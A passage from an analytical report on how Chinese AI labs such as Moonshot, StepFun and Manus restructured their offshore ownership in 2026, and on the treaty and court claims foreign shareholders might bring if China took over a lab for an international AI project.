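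In June the early backers of Manus, including HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent, planned to buy it back from Meta for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026), citing The Information. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. On 11 August it told users that it was returning to independent operation and would delete some data that certain users had generated since the day of the Meta announcement. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that those users had until 23 August to copy it.

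Less than two months later, on 8 October, Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, with Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also taking part, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Peng's newsletter post *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026) adds that Manus was reopening its Beijing office and hiring heavily. It is not public how much Meta finally received, whether Manus became a Chinese company, or whether Benchmark got its old stake back.

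Offshore incorporation evidently did not protect Meta. Meta owned Manus through Singapore and most of Manus's staff had left China, yet the sale was reversed and the company refinanced in less than six months. Meta's reasons for complying are not public, but the people involved probably mattered more than the shares. If the founders cannot leave China, or are afraid to go back, no court in Singapore can solve that problem for the company's owner. Most Chinese labs have far more of their staff in China than Manus had.

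The case is weaker evidence about a takeover without compensation, because an owner who stood to lose everything would have had more reason to resist. If the buyback went ahead as planned, Meta got back about what it had reportedly paid. Manus also went back to private investors, some of whom had just sold it, rather than to the state.

Chambers points out that the shares were probably the easiest part to return. Meta could give back its equity and Manus could delete data, but separating integrated systems and teams is harder, and nobody can return what Meta's engineers learned. A government that put a lab in an international project and later wanted it back would have the same difficulty.

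### Less American money

Three days before the Manus order, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the NDRC had told labs such as Moonshot and StepFun not to accept American capital without approval. The Taiwanese financial site cnyes summarises the report. Officials reportedly made a similar decision about sales of ByteDance shares. The guidance is not public, and the law firm Withers also cites only news reports for it.

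If the report is accurate, investors had no published rule or formal decision to challenge. The guidance covers new investment, so it does not force existing American shareholders to sell. But they may find it harder to sell at a good price. ByteDance's investors cash out by selling to other investors or to the company, and there are fewer bidders if American buyers need Beijing's approval.

The American government is also restricting investment in Chinese AI companies. Its rule of January 2025 bans some investments and requires investors to report others to the Treasury after the deal closes. Investors cannot ask for clearance in advance, so they must judge for themselves whether a deal is legal. American authorities reportedly scrutinised Benchmark's investment in Manus too. By October 2026, according to Peng, the United States had issued its first fine under its outbound investment rules,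 over a Chinese robotics deal.

Few American funds would therefore return even if Beijing dropped its guidance. But existing American stakes will shrink only slowly. For example, if a fund owns 5% of a lab and doesn't take part in a funding round that gives new investors 10%, it still owns 4.5%.

### The pressure on red-chip listings

Hong Kong counts as abroad under the CSRC's 2023 filing rules, so labs need the regulator's clearance to list there. Under these rules, a red-chip company can list its offshore parent, with or without a VIE, and a mainland company can list its own shares, called H-shares, as Zhipu did.

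In March 2026 the regulator confirmed that it had told some red-chip companies to unwind their structures first. According to Withers, the regulator did this through comments on their filings or in "one-to-one guidance", and cited concerns about unclear ownership and regulatory risk. Caixin reports that the regulator denied there was a general ban. Teleborsa's *Moonshot AI prepara l'IPO a Hong Kong* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, also mentions fears of capital flight.

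Clearances for red-chip companies to list in Hong Kong fell sharply, though the published counts are hard to reconcile. Withers reports one clearance in the first quarter of 2026, against about 20 in a comparable period of 2025. The law firm Han Kun, cited in The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure*, found that a fifth of the 131 Hong Kong listings China approved in all of 2025 involved offshore holdings, or about 26 companies, not all of them red chips. Both counts can be right only if most of that year's approvals for companies with offshore holdings came within a few months.

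Companies with VIEs seem to fare worst. They make up only 6% of the clearances since 2023, and according to Caixin they waited 475 days, against 252 and 190 days for other companies. These figures are unconfirmed, and the 475 days could be a mean or a median. The shorter waits presumably belong to red chips without VIEs and to mainland companies. The software maker Manycore Tech, cleared in February, was the only company with a VIE to get clearance in early 2026. In the month to mid-April, seven red-chip applications moved forward, none from a company with a VIE. The CSRC therefore seems to object more to control by contract than to a Cayman parent.

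If these figures are roughly right, a lab saves little time by keeping its VIE. Caixin estimates that dismantling the structure delays a listing by 6 to 12 months. Adding the 190 days that a mainland company presumably waits gives about 370 to 555 days, and the 475 days for a company with a VIE is near the middle of that range. The main reason to dismantle is that the application might otherwise never succeed. Even so, the law firm King & Wood Mallesons advised AI companies on 1 April not to rush into dismantling in response to market sentiment.

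The CSRC's power over a company depends on the company wanting to list. ByteDance has gone without a listing for years, so the CSRC has little to withhold from it. MiniMax, which Caixin describes as having a VIE, listed in January before the pressure became public. Alibaba kept its Cayman parent when it sold shares in August. Only companies that needed a first listing in 2026 or 2027 had to change their ownership structure.

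### Taking Moonshot apart

Moonshot had extensive offshore ownership to undo. It had raised more than $2.2 billion offshore from investors such as Alibaba, Tencent and HSG, while its founder, Yang Zhilin, was the registered owner of 79% of its Chinese company. If that company was Moonshot's VIE, as Caixin's account implies, Yang held much of the 79% as a nominee for the group.

In the central step, the Cayman company buys back the investors' shares, and the investors can then put the money directly into the Chinese company that runs Kimi, according to wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report based on insiders. The investors then own shares in the Chinese company, and the Cayman company can close.

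Before that, the investors have to agree on what they will get. Their offshore shares came with negotiated rights, such as redemption rights, and Caixin expected complicated talks about these rights, exits and options. Each investor presumably wants to keep the same percentage and protections in the new company, but Chinese company law may not allow every term that Cayman law did.

Paying for the buyback is also difficult, because a lab spends the money it raises. Caixin mentions circular transactions and bridge loans as the usual solutions. In a simplified example, which is not Moonshot's actual plan, the Cayman company has to pay out $2.2 billion but can borrow only $200 million. It buys out a first group of investors, who put the $200 million into the Chinese company. The Chinese company uses that money to buy part of the foreign-owned subsidiary from the offshore group, so the $200 million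 returns to the Cayman company, which buys out the next group. After eleven rounds, all the investors have moved to the Chinese company, and the Cayman company repays the loan from the last payment it receives. These purchases can also bring the subsidiary, which often owns the code and patents, under the Chinese company.

Each round crosses the border twice and must comply with currency controls. The founders' original registrations with the currency regulator are also scrutinized, which can reveal mistakes made years earlier. The CSRC looks at the same details. In April it asked two other applicants with red-chip structures about the terms, pricing and taxes of their restructurings and about their round-trip investments.

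Caixin lists three taxes: 10% withheld on payments leaving China, possibly 10% on the indirect transfer of a Chinese business, and 20% on the founders' income. Suppose a fund invested $20 million and now receives $200 million for its shares, which it wants to reinvest in the same company. If the authorities tax the transfer, the fund owes $18 million on its gain of $180 million. It must either find that cash elsewhere or reinvest only $182 million, which leaves it with a stake 9% smaller. A buyback at the original price would show no gain, but the tax authority might not accept that price.

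Moonshot also has to end the VIE contracts, release the pledges over the nominees' shares and replace its staff options. An option on shares of a Cayman company is worthless once that company is gone, so employees need new rights in the Chinese one. The terms Moonshot offered its staff are not public, but they could strongly affect whether employees stay.

According to Teleborsa, Moonshot would use a joint-venture structure that lets foreign funds keep their stakes and the company continue to raise dollars. Investors who preferred to leave could presumably keep the buyback money instead of reinvesting it, if Moonshot could fund the buyback.

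The process took roughly the time that Caixin had predicted:

- In April Moonshot was still undecided.
- By 19 May it had told investors that it would dismantle the structure.
- In July it had begun to do so and asked shareholders to approve a Hong Kong listing, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough*.
- The restructuring was close to completion when the Wall Street Journal reported on it in the autumn, and the German trade magazine Dr. Web covered the end of the Cayman company on 14 November (Seyfferth (2026), in *Moonshot AI löst vor dem Börsengang die Cayman-Holding auf*).

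Moonshot has since filed confidentially for its listing, according to a Chinese media report cited in Osawa's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. The company has not publicly confirmed that every step is complete. It hopes to list in the first quarter of 2027 and raise up to $5 billion, according to The Business Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO*.

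### StepFun went first

StepFun had less reason to hesitate about moving onshore because much of its money came from the Chinese state. Two people with knowledge of the decision told Reuters in April that this was why the company considered an onshore structure more appropriate.

State shareholders make an offshore listing harder because they need approval for an outbound investment, and must follow the procedures for state assets, before they can hold shares in a foreign parent. Caixin also reports that regulators wonder why a company with so much domestic capital needs an offshore parent. Moving onshore removed paperwork for StepFun's largest group of backers, whereas Moonshot had to renegotiate with nearly all of its backers.

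According to Caixin, on 3 April StepFun turned its main Shanghai company into a joint-stock company, the form it needs for a listing. The Standard's *Stepfun, China's AI Six Tigers, finishes new US$2.5b funding round* dates the change to late April. By May, StepFun was reported to have dismantled its offshore structure and to be raising $2.5 billion. 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026) relayed a report that it might file for a Hong Kong listing as early as 8 June, at a valuation of up to $12 billion.

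The listing has not happened. On 24 November the Communist Party's anti-corruption body announced an investigation into Chen Jining, the party chief of Shanghai, who had promoted AI investment there. StepFun suspended its plans shortly afterwards, according to two people cited in *Chinese AI firms halt IPO plans after Shanghai party chief's downfall*, a Reuters report in The Standard. The CSRC is reviewing investments linked to Chen, but Reuters has found no wrongdoing by StepFun. State backing made the company's move onshore simple, but it also exposed the company to Chen's downfall.

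### Would the investors have agreed without a listing?

Moonshot's investors had strong reasons to cooperate. The company was worth a little over $20 billion in May, more than $30 billion in July and about $50 billion by the autumn, so their shares more than doubled in value during the transfer. If they had refused, they would probably have been left with Cayman shares in a company that could not list. Investors with redemption rights could in theory have asked for their money back, but a lab can't return money it has already spent on computers.

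The investors' consent is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to a takeover. They wanted a listing, and the CSRC could refuse it. A state takeover would normally rule out a listing, so the threat to withhold one would no longer work. Investors with nothing left to gain from cooperating may well sue, refuse to sign or try to hold on to assets abroad.

StepFun is a slightly better test, because its investors gave up the offshore structure and have so far received no listing in return. But they did not know this when they agreed, and many of them are state-owned. StepFun's case does suggest that investors cannot rely on getting a listing. The Financial Times reported in November that the CSRC had informally told banks to pause listings. Zhipu's shares had also fallen more than 85% from their June peak, and MiniMax's had dropped below their issue price. If Beijing wanted to move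 more labs onshore in 2027, it might find their investors harder to persuade.

The Manus case comes closer to a takeover because Meta had nothing obvious to gain from the order, though Meta seems to have got its money back. The known cases from 2026 show that the government can make an offshore owner comply within months when the owner's losses are moderate. None of them involved a foreign shareholder who had to give up a large stake for nothing, so they don't show how hard such a shareholder would fight.

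### Do the foreign owners leave?

Onshoring mostly changes the legal form of foreign ownership. If Moonshot's joint venture works as reported, the same funds will own much the same business. During its move, StepFun even added an investor from outside the mainland, the Hong Kong government's investment company. Under the NDRC's measures, the security review treats Hong Kong investors much like foreign ones.

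A listing could bring in more foreign shareholders. If Moonshot sold $5 billion of new shares at a pre-sale valuation of $50 billion, the buyers would own about 9% of the company, and they could include anyone who can trade in Hong Kong. It is unclear how the guidance against American capital would apply to these buyers. The security-review measures leave purchases on stock exchanges to separate rules.

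The investors' legal position changes much more than their percentages:

| | Cayman parent with a VIE | Mainland company |
|---|---|---|
| What the investor owns | Shares in the Cayman company | Shares in the Chinese company |
| Claim on the licensed business | Contracts of uncertain validity | The same shares |
| Limits on foreign ownership | Unsettled for control by contract | Apply directly |
| Where shareholders would mainly sue | Cayman courts, and American ones if the company is listed there | Chinese courts or arbitrators |
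| Where ownership is on record | The Cayman company's share register | Registers in China, and in Hong Kong after a listing |

The investors are better off in one respect, because nobody can take the licensed business from them by voiding the contracts. If the state wanted their shares, it would have to buy or expropriate them openly. But it could do so entirely within China, without a Cayman director's signature, and no Cayman court could order the company to reverse a transfer.

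The direct limits on foreign ownership could also force some investors to sell shares later. The negative list caps foreign stakes in prohibited businesses that list abroad at 30% in total and 10% for any one investor. As a mainland company, Moonshot will no longer be able to argue that these caps don't apply to it. If regulators decided that a public chatbot was a prohibited content business, Alibaba, legally a foreign shareholder with about 36% in 2024, would probably have to sell some of its shares. The plan to let foreign funds stay suggests that regulators do not currently classify chatbots that way, and Moonshot's prospectus should make this clearer.

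Moving a lab onshore would ease a takeover mainly by leaving the state fewer people and documents to deal with abroad. So far this applies to two of the smaller developers. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent still have Cayman parents, and none is known to be planning to dissolve its parent.

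## What could foreign shareholders claim after a takeover?

If the Chinese state took over a lab, foreign shareholders probably would not get it back, but they could claim compensation. Their strongest claim would be against the state, under an investment treaty. A claim against the offshore holding company or its directors, in Cayman or American courts, would be easier to start, but much of any money recovered would come from other shareholders. A claim against the nominee shareholders in China would be nearly worthless.

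In an investment treaty, each state promises to treat the other's investors fairly and to pay them if it expropriates their property. Most treaties let an investor take the state to a tribunal of independent arbitrators instead of suing in its courts. China has 148 bilateral investment treaties, according to Chambers and Partners' *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (2025). They differ a lot in what they cover, and China has none with the United States.

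### What a modern treaty promises

The 2012 investment agreement between China, Japan and South Korea is a fairly generous example. It protects assets that an investor owns or controls "directly or indirectly", which should include a Chinese business held through a Cayman company. The protected assets include shares, loans, contract rights and intellectual property. China may expropriate them only for a public purpose, without discrimination and with due process. It must pay their fair market value, with interest, in money the investor can convert and take abroad.

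The tribunal would value the shares as of the day China announced or carried out the expropriation, whichever came first. It must ignore any change in value caused by earlier news of the expropriation. If a lab's shares collapsed after a leak about a takeover, as TAL's did after the tutoring policy leaked, its Japanese shareholders could still claim the price from before the leak.

An investor with a complaint first asks China's commerce ministry for talks. If they don't reach a settlement within four months, the investor can go to arbitration, although China may require an administrative review of up to four months. China consented to arbitration when it signed the agreement, so it cannot stop a case by refusing to take part.

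The state could take over a lab without taking the shares, for example by giving orders to its managers. The agreement also covers such measures if they are "equivalent to expropriation", and tribunals generally ask whether the investor has lost nearly all the value or control of the investment. Shareholders in Moonshot, which does little besides AI, could probably show this. ByteDance's shareholders would find it harder if the state took only the AI division, because they would still own shares in a company with Douyin and TikTok. They would have to rely on the promise of "fair and equitable treatment", which is vaguer and makes the result harder to predict.

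### What could SIG use?

SIG, General Atlantic and KKR are American, so they have no treaty of their own to rely on. They could try to sue China in an American court, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Claims Settlement Commission of the United States* notes that sovereign immunity often bars such suits. Immunity means one state's courts will not normally judge another state. The exceptions mainly cover a state's commercial dealings, which do not include seizing a company.

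SIG could also ask the US government to take up its case, but ByteDance's Cayman parent makes this harder. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice held that Belgium could not claim on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company, because the injury was to the company. Under the same rule, a claim for ByteDance's parent would fall to the United Kingdom, which conducts the Cayman Islands' foreign relations and has no obvious reason to enter a dispute with China over SIG's investment. Two governments can ignore this rule if they agree on a settlement, but it weakens the US government's legal position if China refuses to negotiate.

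A third possibility is to hold the shares through a company in a country that does have a treaty. Han Kun (2026) warns Chinese companies abroad that tribunals will reject a claim if the investor set up this structure after the dispute was foreseeable. The tobacco company Philip Morris lost a case against Australia in 2015 for this reason. It had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company after the government announced plain packaging for cigarettes, and then sued under Hong Kong's treaty with Australia.

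If SIG moved its ByteDance shares to a company in a treaty country now, China could argue that the dispute was already foreseeable because of the reported April 2026 guidance against American capital. SIG would answer that the guidance concerned new investment and that nobody had announced a takeover. I think SIG would have the stronger argument today, but it would quickly lose that advantage if Beijing began to discuss an international project in public. SIG may already hold the shares through a treaty country, but the owning company's name is not public.

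### SoftBank, Prosus and the British treaty

SoftBank can use two treaties. Japan's 1988 treaty with China lets an investor insist on arbitration only over the amount of compensation. The 2012 agreement extends this right to any breach that causes a loss, so SoftBank would presumably choose that one. But SoftBank has disposed of nearly all its Alibaba shares, so it has little left to claim for. If it still holds ByteDance shares through its Vision Fund, it could claim only for its part of the fund.

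Prosus, Tencent's Dutch investor, probably has the best position of the large shareholders, because the Netherlands signed a new investment treaty with China in 2001. *Crossing the Ocean By Feeling For the BITs* (Irwin, 2017) finds that China dropped its old restrictions on arbitration in almost every treaty it signed after 1998. Prosus would still have to show that the Dutch treaty covers a Chinese business held through Tencent's Cayman parent.

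Britain's 1986 investment treaty with China does not appear to protect the Cayman parents themselves, even though the Cayman Islands are a British territory. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement concerning the Promotion and Reciprocal Protection of Investments* (1986) protects only companies from the United Kingdom proper and from territories to which the two governments have extended it by an exchange of notes. No such exchange with China is known for the Cayman Islands, though Britain did extend its treaty with Belize to them, as the UK Parliament's *Exchange of Notes between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1986) records. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that the Chinese treaty does not cover Jersey either.

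British investors who own shares in a lab could still try to claim in their own name. The UK's treaty with China might help them because it has an unusual condition that China may expropriate only for a public purpose "related to the internal needs" of the country. A takeover for China's own defence would meet this condition, but a takeover to give the lab to a group of governments might not. China could reply that it needs safe AI too. No tribunal is known to have considered the phrase in a case like this, and the treaty's narrow arbitration clause might prevent one from doing so.

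### Does Singapore or Hong Kong help?

A Singapore company can bring a dispute against China under the investment agreement between China and the ASEAN countries of Southeast Asia. But the agreement has a denial-of-benefits article, which usually lets a state refuse protection to a shell company that outsiders own and that does no real business in the treaty country. An American fund that invests through a shell company in Singapore would therefore have a weak claim, while a Singaporean fund with its own staff and money would have a better one. The agreement also has a security exception, which China would surely invoke over frontier AI.

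Meta owned Manus through a Singapore company with real employees. It is not known to have brought a treaty claim when China ordered it to undo the purchase. If it really got back about what it had paid, it had little to claim.

The Hong Kong company in a typical offshore structure does not help foreign shareholders bring a claim against China. According to Nelson (2017), a lawyer at Skadden, investors from Hong Kong and Macau have counted as Chinese under China's treaties with Peru and Laos. That helped them in claims against those countries, but Chinese investors cannot use China's treaties against China. A separate 2017 investment agreement between the mainland and Hong Kong offers mediation but no international arbitration. Hong Kong also has its own investment treaties, but these concern how the Hong Kong government treats foreigners in Hong Kong.

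### The limit in the older treaties

Under China's 1986 treaty with Britain, an investor can demand arbitration only for a dispute "concerning an amount of compensation". Law.asia lists similar clauses in China's older treaties with Australia, Argentina, Bulgaria and Denmark. If China announced that it was expropriating a lab and offered the British shareholders $1 billion for shares they thought were worth $3 billion, arbitrators could decide the price.

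Suppose a Chinese court voids the lab's VIE contracts and the government denies expropriating anything. On a narrow reading of the clause, there is then no amount to dispute, and the arbitrators have to stop. That reading would let a state escape arbitration just by denying that it had taken anything. According to Law.asia, two tribunals have rejected it and examined whether an expropriation had taken place. But in 2023 a tribunal accepted the narrow reading and dismissed a claim against China by AsiaPhos, a Singaporean mining company that relied on a 1985 treaty.

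Investors have tried to get around such limits with *most-favoured-nation* clauses, in which a state promises them treatment as good as it gives investors from any other country. A British fund could argue that this entitles it to the wider arbitration rights that a Dutch fund has. This argument has a poor record under Chinese treaties. In 2017 a tribunal rejected a version of it from a South Korean property developer that had missed the deadline for suing China, and the 2012 agreement expressly rules it out.

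The old clauses are therefore worst for investors in a VIE. If China openly expropriated ordinary shares, their owners could at least dispute the amount of compensation.

### Would a tribunal protect a VIE?

Treaties often protect only investments that comply with the host state's law, so China could argue that investors who used VIE contracts to evade its ownership rules have no claim. No published award seems to have decided this question for a Chinese VIE. *Knocking on Arbitrators' Doors* (Zhang, 2021), a doctoral thesis on who may bring treaty claims, devotes a chapter to it and treats the VIE structure as a risk for investors.

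The most worrying precedent for foreign shareholders is *Fraport v. Philippines*. Fraport, which runs Frankfurt airport, invested in a Philippine company that was to build and operate a new terminal in Manila. Philippine law limited foreigners to 40% of such a business and forbade them to control it by other means. Fraport's direct shareholding was within the limit, but secret agreements with the other shareholders gave it a decisive say in management.

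The project collapsed, the government took the terminal, and Fraport claimed under Germany's treaty with the Philippines. In 2007 a majority of the tribunal refused to hear the case because the treaty protected assets "accepted in accordance with" local law, and Fraport had knowingly broken that law. A review committee annulled the award in 2010 because the tribunal had not given the parties a fair chance to comment on some of the evidence. Fraport filed a new claim, and in 2014 a second tribunal also refused jurisdiction because of the secret agreements.

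The case is uncomfortably similar to a VIE, because in both a foreigner uses private contracts to get control that it could not get through shares. The British treaty with China also has similar wording, covering assets that a state has "accepted as investment" in accordance with its laws. The 2012 agreement does not include this condition in its definition of an investment, but it says that each state admits investments subject to its laws on "foreign ownership and control", and China would rely on that phrase.

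Fraport also lost protection for the shares it was allowed to own. If a tribunal followed this approach with a Chinese lab, investors might lose their claim for the legal, foreign-owned subsidiary as well as their claim for the VIE. This would matter a great deal at Alibaba, where the major VIEs hold only about 7% of the group's assets. It would be more sensible for a tribunal to separate the two and compensate the investors for the subsidiary, but the Fraport awards do not guarantee this.

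### Twenty years of toleration

Investors would reply that VIEs are not secret. Alibaba's annual report says that its VIEs operate in businesses where foreign investment "is restricted or prohibited". Chinese authorities have watched companies list with VIEs since 2000, and have taxed these companies, reviewed their mergers and sometimes cleared their listings. China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, argues that the authorities have always implicitly acknowledged the model because denying its legality could have stalled whole industries.

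The first Fraport tribunal gave some support to this kind of reply. It said that a government should not be able to use a breach of its own law as a defence if it knowingly overlooked the breach and endorsed the investment. This did not help Fraport, because the Philippine government had not known about the agreements. Investors in a VIE could easily prove that China knew about the structure, but endorsement would be harder to prove because China has carefully avoided giving it for two decades.

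A company that the CSRC cleared with its VIE in place has the best evidence that China endorsed the structure. China would answer that the CSRC regulates listings and cannot waive the negative list. It would also point to the prospectuses, which warn at length that the authorities may find the VIE contracts illegal. An investor who bought shares after reading such a warning can hardly claim to have relied on a promise.

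Tribunals usually judge an investment's legality by the law in force when the investor made it. If the State Council now declared that control by contract is foreign investment, the contracts ByteDance signed years ago would not be illegal from the start as a result. The investors could argue that the new rule was itself an expropriation.

My guess is that a tribunal would not dismiss a claim over a well-known VIE entirely, but might well reduce the award. The risk to shareholders is much higher in a field closed to foreign investors, such as news, than in one where they may own up to half of a company.

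The problem disappears for labs that move onshore. An investor in the new Moonshot would own registered shares in a Chinese company, and China could hardly say that it had never accepted the investment. The British treaty expressly protects British shareholders in Chinese companies and lets them arbitrate over the amount of compensation. Moving onshore thus removes the Cayman courts' role but strengthens treaty claims, at least for investors whose country has a treaty with China.

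### Yukos and the use of shell companies

*Yukos v. Russia* is the most encouraging case for shareholders. Yukos was Russia's largest oil company until the state broke it up in the mid-2000s through tax demands, seizures and a bankruptcy. Its majority shareholders were three offshore companies in Cyprus and the Isle of Man. Russians ultimately controlled these companies, which brought claims against Russia under the Energy Charter Treaty, an agreement on energy investment.

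Russia objected that these were shell companies and the dispute was really between Russia and Russians. The tribunal held that, under the treaty, only a company's place of incorporation mattered. In 2014 it awarded the three companies about $50 billion. By the same logic, the ultimate owners of a Chinese lab's shareholders might not matter if the applicable treaty has no rule against shell companies. China is not bound by the Energy Charter Treaty, so nobody could use that treaty against a takeover of a lab.

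The tribunal also found that the claimants had evaded taxes, but it did not dismiss the case. It cut the damages by 25%, from roughly $67 billion, as WilmerHale's *Investor State Award Enforced Despite Bribery Allegation* (2026) explains. A tribunal that objected to a VIE could likewise reduce the damages instead of dismissing the claim.

Russia later argued that an English court should not enforce the award because the investors' backers had acquired Yukos through bribery. The High Court disagreed in early 2026. Illegality in the original investment is for the tribunal to consider, and an English court will rarely reopen the matter afterwards. In a VIE case, China would therefore have to win the argument about the negative list in the arbitration, because it would probably be too late to raise it in an English court.

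### Collecting from a state

A shareholder who wins an arbitration award may still need a court to enforce it. If the award comes from ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, courts in member states must treat it as a final judgment, according to Chambers and Partners. Courts enforce awards from other tribunals under the New York Convention, a treaty that lets them refuse on a few grounds. A foreign investor could not count on the convention in China, because the Supreme People's Court said in 1987 that China would not apply it to disputes between foreign investors and the host government.

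The investor must then overcome state immunity twice, first by persuading a foreign court to hear the case and then by finding property that the court is willing to seize. England's Court of Appeal rejected Russia's claim to immunity from the Yukos proceedings in February 2025 (Rogers, Beale and colleagues, *The Yukos Saga Continues*, 2025). American courts have been slower, and in August 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington held that judges must decide for themselves whether the state ever agreed to arbitrate (Paul Weiss, *DC Circuit Raises Bar for Establishing Jurisdiction to Enforce Arbitral Awards*).

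The Yukos shareholders have been at it for more than twenty years:

- They started the arbitration in 2005 and won in 2014.
- A Dutch court annulled the award in 2016, and a higher one restored it in 2020. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last appeal in October 2025, which The Moscow Times' *Dutch Supreme Court Upholds $50Bln Payment in Yukos Case* (2025) describes as, in theory, the end of the case there.
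- The English proceedings stood still for eight years. The shareholders won in 2026, but Russia has appealed. In October the Court of Appeal ordered it to put up nearly £1 million as security, because of a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost (Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*).
- The American case went back to the trial court in December 2025 with the question of immunity still open, according to Michelman & Robinson's *D.C. Circuit Clears Way for $50 Billion Yukos Enforcement to Resume*. In November 2026 the judge put it on hold, as Dreid (2026), in *DC Judge Pauses Decade-Old $50B Yukos-Russia Award Suit*, reports.

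With interest, Russia now owes more than $65 billion. The shareholders have collected about $1.9 million, according to The Moscow Times' *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute* (2026). That is about three cents for every thousand dollars owed. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that the money came from auctioning the rights to 18 vodka brands, including Stolichnaya.

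China owns far more abroad than Russia does, but much of it is protected from seizure. Embassies and military property are immune, and American and English law give special protection to the reserves of a foreign central bank. State-owned companies such as China Mobile are normally separate from the state, so shareholders could not seize their ships, factories and bank accounts to pay its debts. They could seize property that the state itself owns and uses commercially, such as an office building it rents out, and perhaps its shares in companies abroad. A claim for SIG's estimated 15% of ByteDance would be worth $60 billion at the valuation of the November buyback, and it seems unlikely that shareholders could find that much property to seize.

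China might still pay more readily than Russia. It wants foreigners to keep buying shares in its companies, and investors with an unpaid award would pursue its officials and state firms in courts around the world. But investors have brought few treaty claims against China, so there is little record of how it behaves after losing a large one.

### Suing the company or its directors

Shareholders in a Cayman company can sue in the Cayman Islands whatever their nationality. A member of the British Parliament asked about investors and pension funds harmed by Chinese actors, and the minister Doughty (2025) answered in *Cayman Islands* that the islands' courts are independent and offer ways to challenge such actions. Final appeals go to the Privy Council in London. The courts are good, but it is less clear whom a shareholder should sue and for what.

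If the state seized a lab by force, the company would be a victim too. A shareholder could hardly blame the directors unless they had helped, for example by signing away the models for a token price or by ignoring a veto in the shareholders' agreement. Even then, because directors owe their duties mainly to the company, a shareholder would normally have to sue in the company's name with the court's permission, and any damages would go to the company. Courts that follow English law generally do not let shareholders recover separately for a fall in the value of their shares when the company has its own claim for the same loss.

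Shareholders can also ask a court to wind up the company and distribute what is left. According to Collas Crill's *Caribbean and Bermudian Brief*, a court will typically decline if the shareholder has another remedy and is unreasonably not using it. Shareholders could recover something from a winding-up of ByteDance because the company has a large business outside China. Investors with a redemption right have a simpler claim, since the company owes them a price by contract, but they can collect only what the company can pay.

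In all these cases, the money comes from assets that the shareholders already own together. If SIG forces ByteDance to pay its claim out of TikTok's profits, General Atlantic and the employees are left with less. The Chinese state loses nothing unless it also wanted those overseas assets.

Investors could sue for securities fraud in American courts, as they did after the tutoring ban, but Alibaba's long warnings about its VIEs would make it difficult to show that the company misled them. They would have a better case if the company had known of a planned takeover and kept quiet while it sold shares. An American court would also refuse, in most circumstances, to declare a Chinese government act within China invalid. A judgment against directors who live in China is mostly unenforceable there, as Fried and Kamar point out about Chinese companies in general.

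### Suing the nominee shareholders

Nominees who obeyed the state instead of the offshore group would break the VIE contracts. But the contracts give the claim to the foreign-owned subsidiary, which is a company in China. After a takeover, the state would control the subsidiary's managers and seal, and would be very unlikely to let them sue.

Even if the offshore group somehow kept control of the subsidiary, it would have to bring its claim before Chinese arbitrators or judges, who might find the contracts void, as the Shanghai arbitrators did. A nominee could also argue that a government order made the contract impossible to perform, which Chinese law accepts as an excuse in principle.

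Even a complete victory in court against the nominees would recover little money. Alibaba's nominee Fang Jiang appears to be very rich, but the assets of the major VIEs are worth about sixty times as much as Jiang's Alibaba shares.

### Settling all the claims at once

Governments can also settle such losses with a lump sum. The state that took the property pays the owners' home state, which gives up all its citizens' claims and divides the money among them. China and the United States did this in 1979 for property that the Communist government had taken from Americans after 1949.

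In 1966 Congress told the Foreign Claims Settlement Commission, a federal body, to decide which American claims against China were valid and how much each was worth. The commission finished in 1972, so the United States had a verified list to negotiate from when the two countries established diplomatic relations in 1979. China agreed to pay $80.5 million, with $30 million due at once and $10.1 million a year until 1984.

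The commission made 381 awards on 657 claims, for losses of $196.9 million. Claimants received $1,000 per award plus 39.03% of the loss, according to the Department of Justice's *Completed Programs*. A company with a recognised loss of $10 million got about $3.9 million. It had waited some thirty years, while American consumer prices roughly tripled, so it recovered perhaps 13 cents on the dollar in real terms.

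Vietnam's settlement with the United States in 1995 was far better for the claimants. The commission had made 192 awards worth $99.5 million, according to the Department of Justice, and Vietnam paid about $208.5 million, enough to cover the losses and interest. The American government held frozen Vietnamese assets, and Vietnam badly wanted normal trade. Shareholders' compensation in a lump-sum deal seems to depend on how much their government can offer or withhold, and on how much it cares about their claims compared with its other aims in the negotiation.

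A treaty founding an international AI project could contain the same kind of settlement. Suppose the project took over ByteDance's AI business, the parties valued it at $100 billion, and foreign investors owned 60% of it. At the 1979 rate of about 41 cents on the dollar, compensating them would cost $24.5 billion, of which SIG would receive about $6 billion. The member governments could share the cost, since they would all be able to use the lab, or they could pay the investors partly with rights to use its models.

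SIG probably couldn't stop such a deal. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president usually settles claims through executive agreements, which don't need the Senate's consent. In 1981 the US Supreme Court upheld the president's power to settle Americans' claims against Iran, but left open whether the claimants could seek compensation from the US government. SIG might still get more from a settlement that paid 41 cents on the dollar than it would without one, since it has no treaty to rely on and little hope in court.

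An agreement between Washington and Beijing could not release a claim by Prosus, a Dutch company covered by a separate treaty. China would have to reach a separate settlement with the Netherlands or bring the Dutch government into the project. Cancelling an old treaty may not end its protection right away either. The British one protects existing investments for fifteen years after it ends. The more countries a lab's shareholders come from, the more governments would have to sign agreements to rule out lawsuits over the project.

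## Which ways of handing a lab to an international project need the shareholders?

An international project could get most of what it wants from a Chinese lab without the shareholders' consent. It would need their consent to buy the offshore holding company, and it might need the consent of that company's board to obtain assets outside China.

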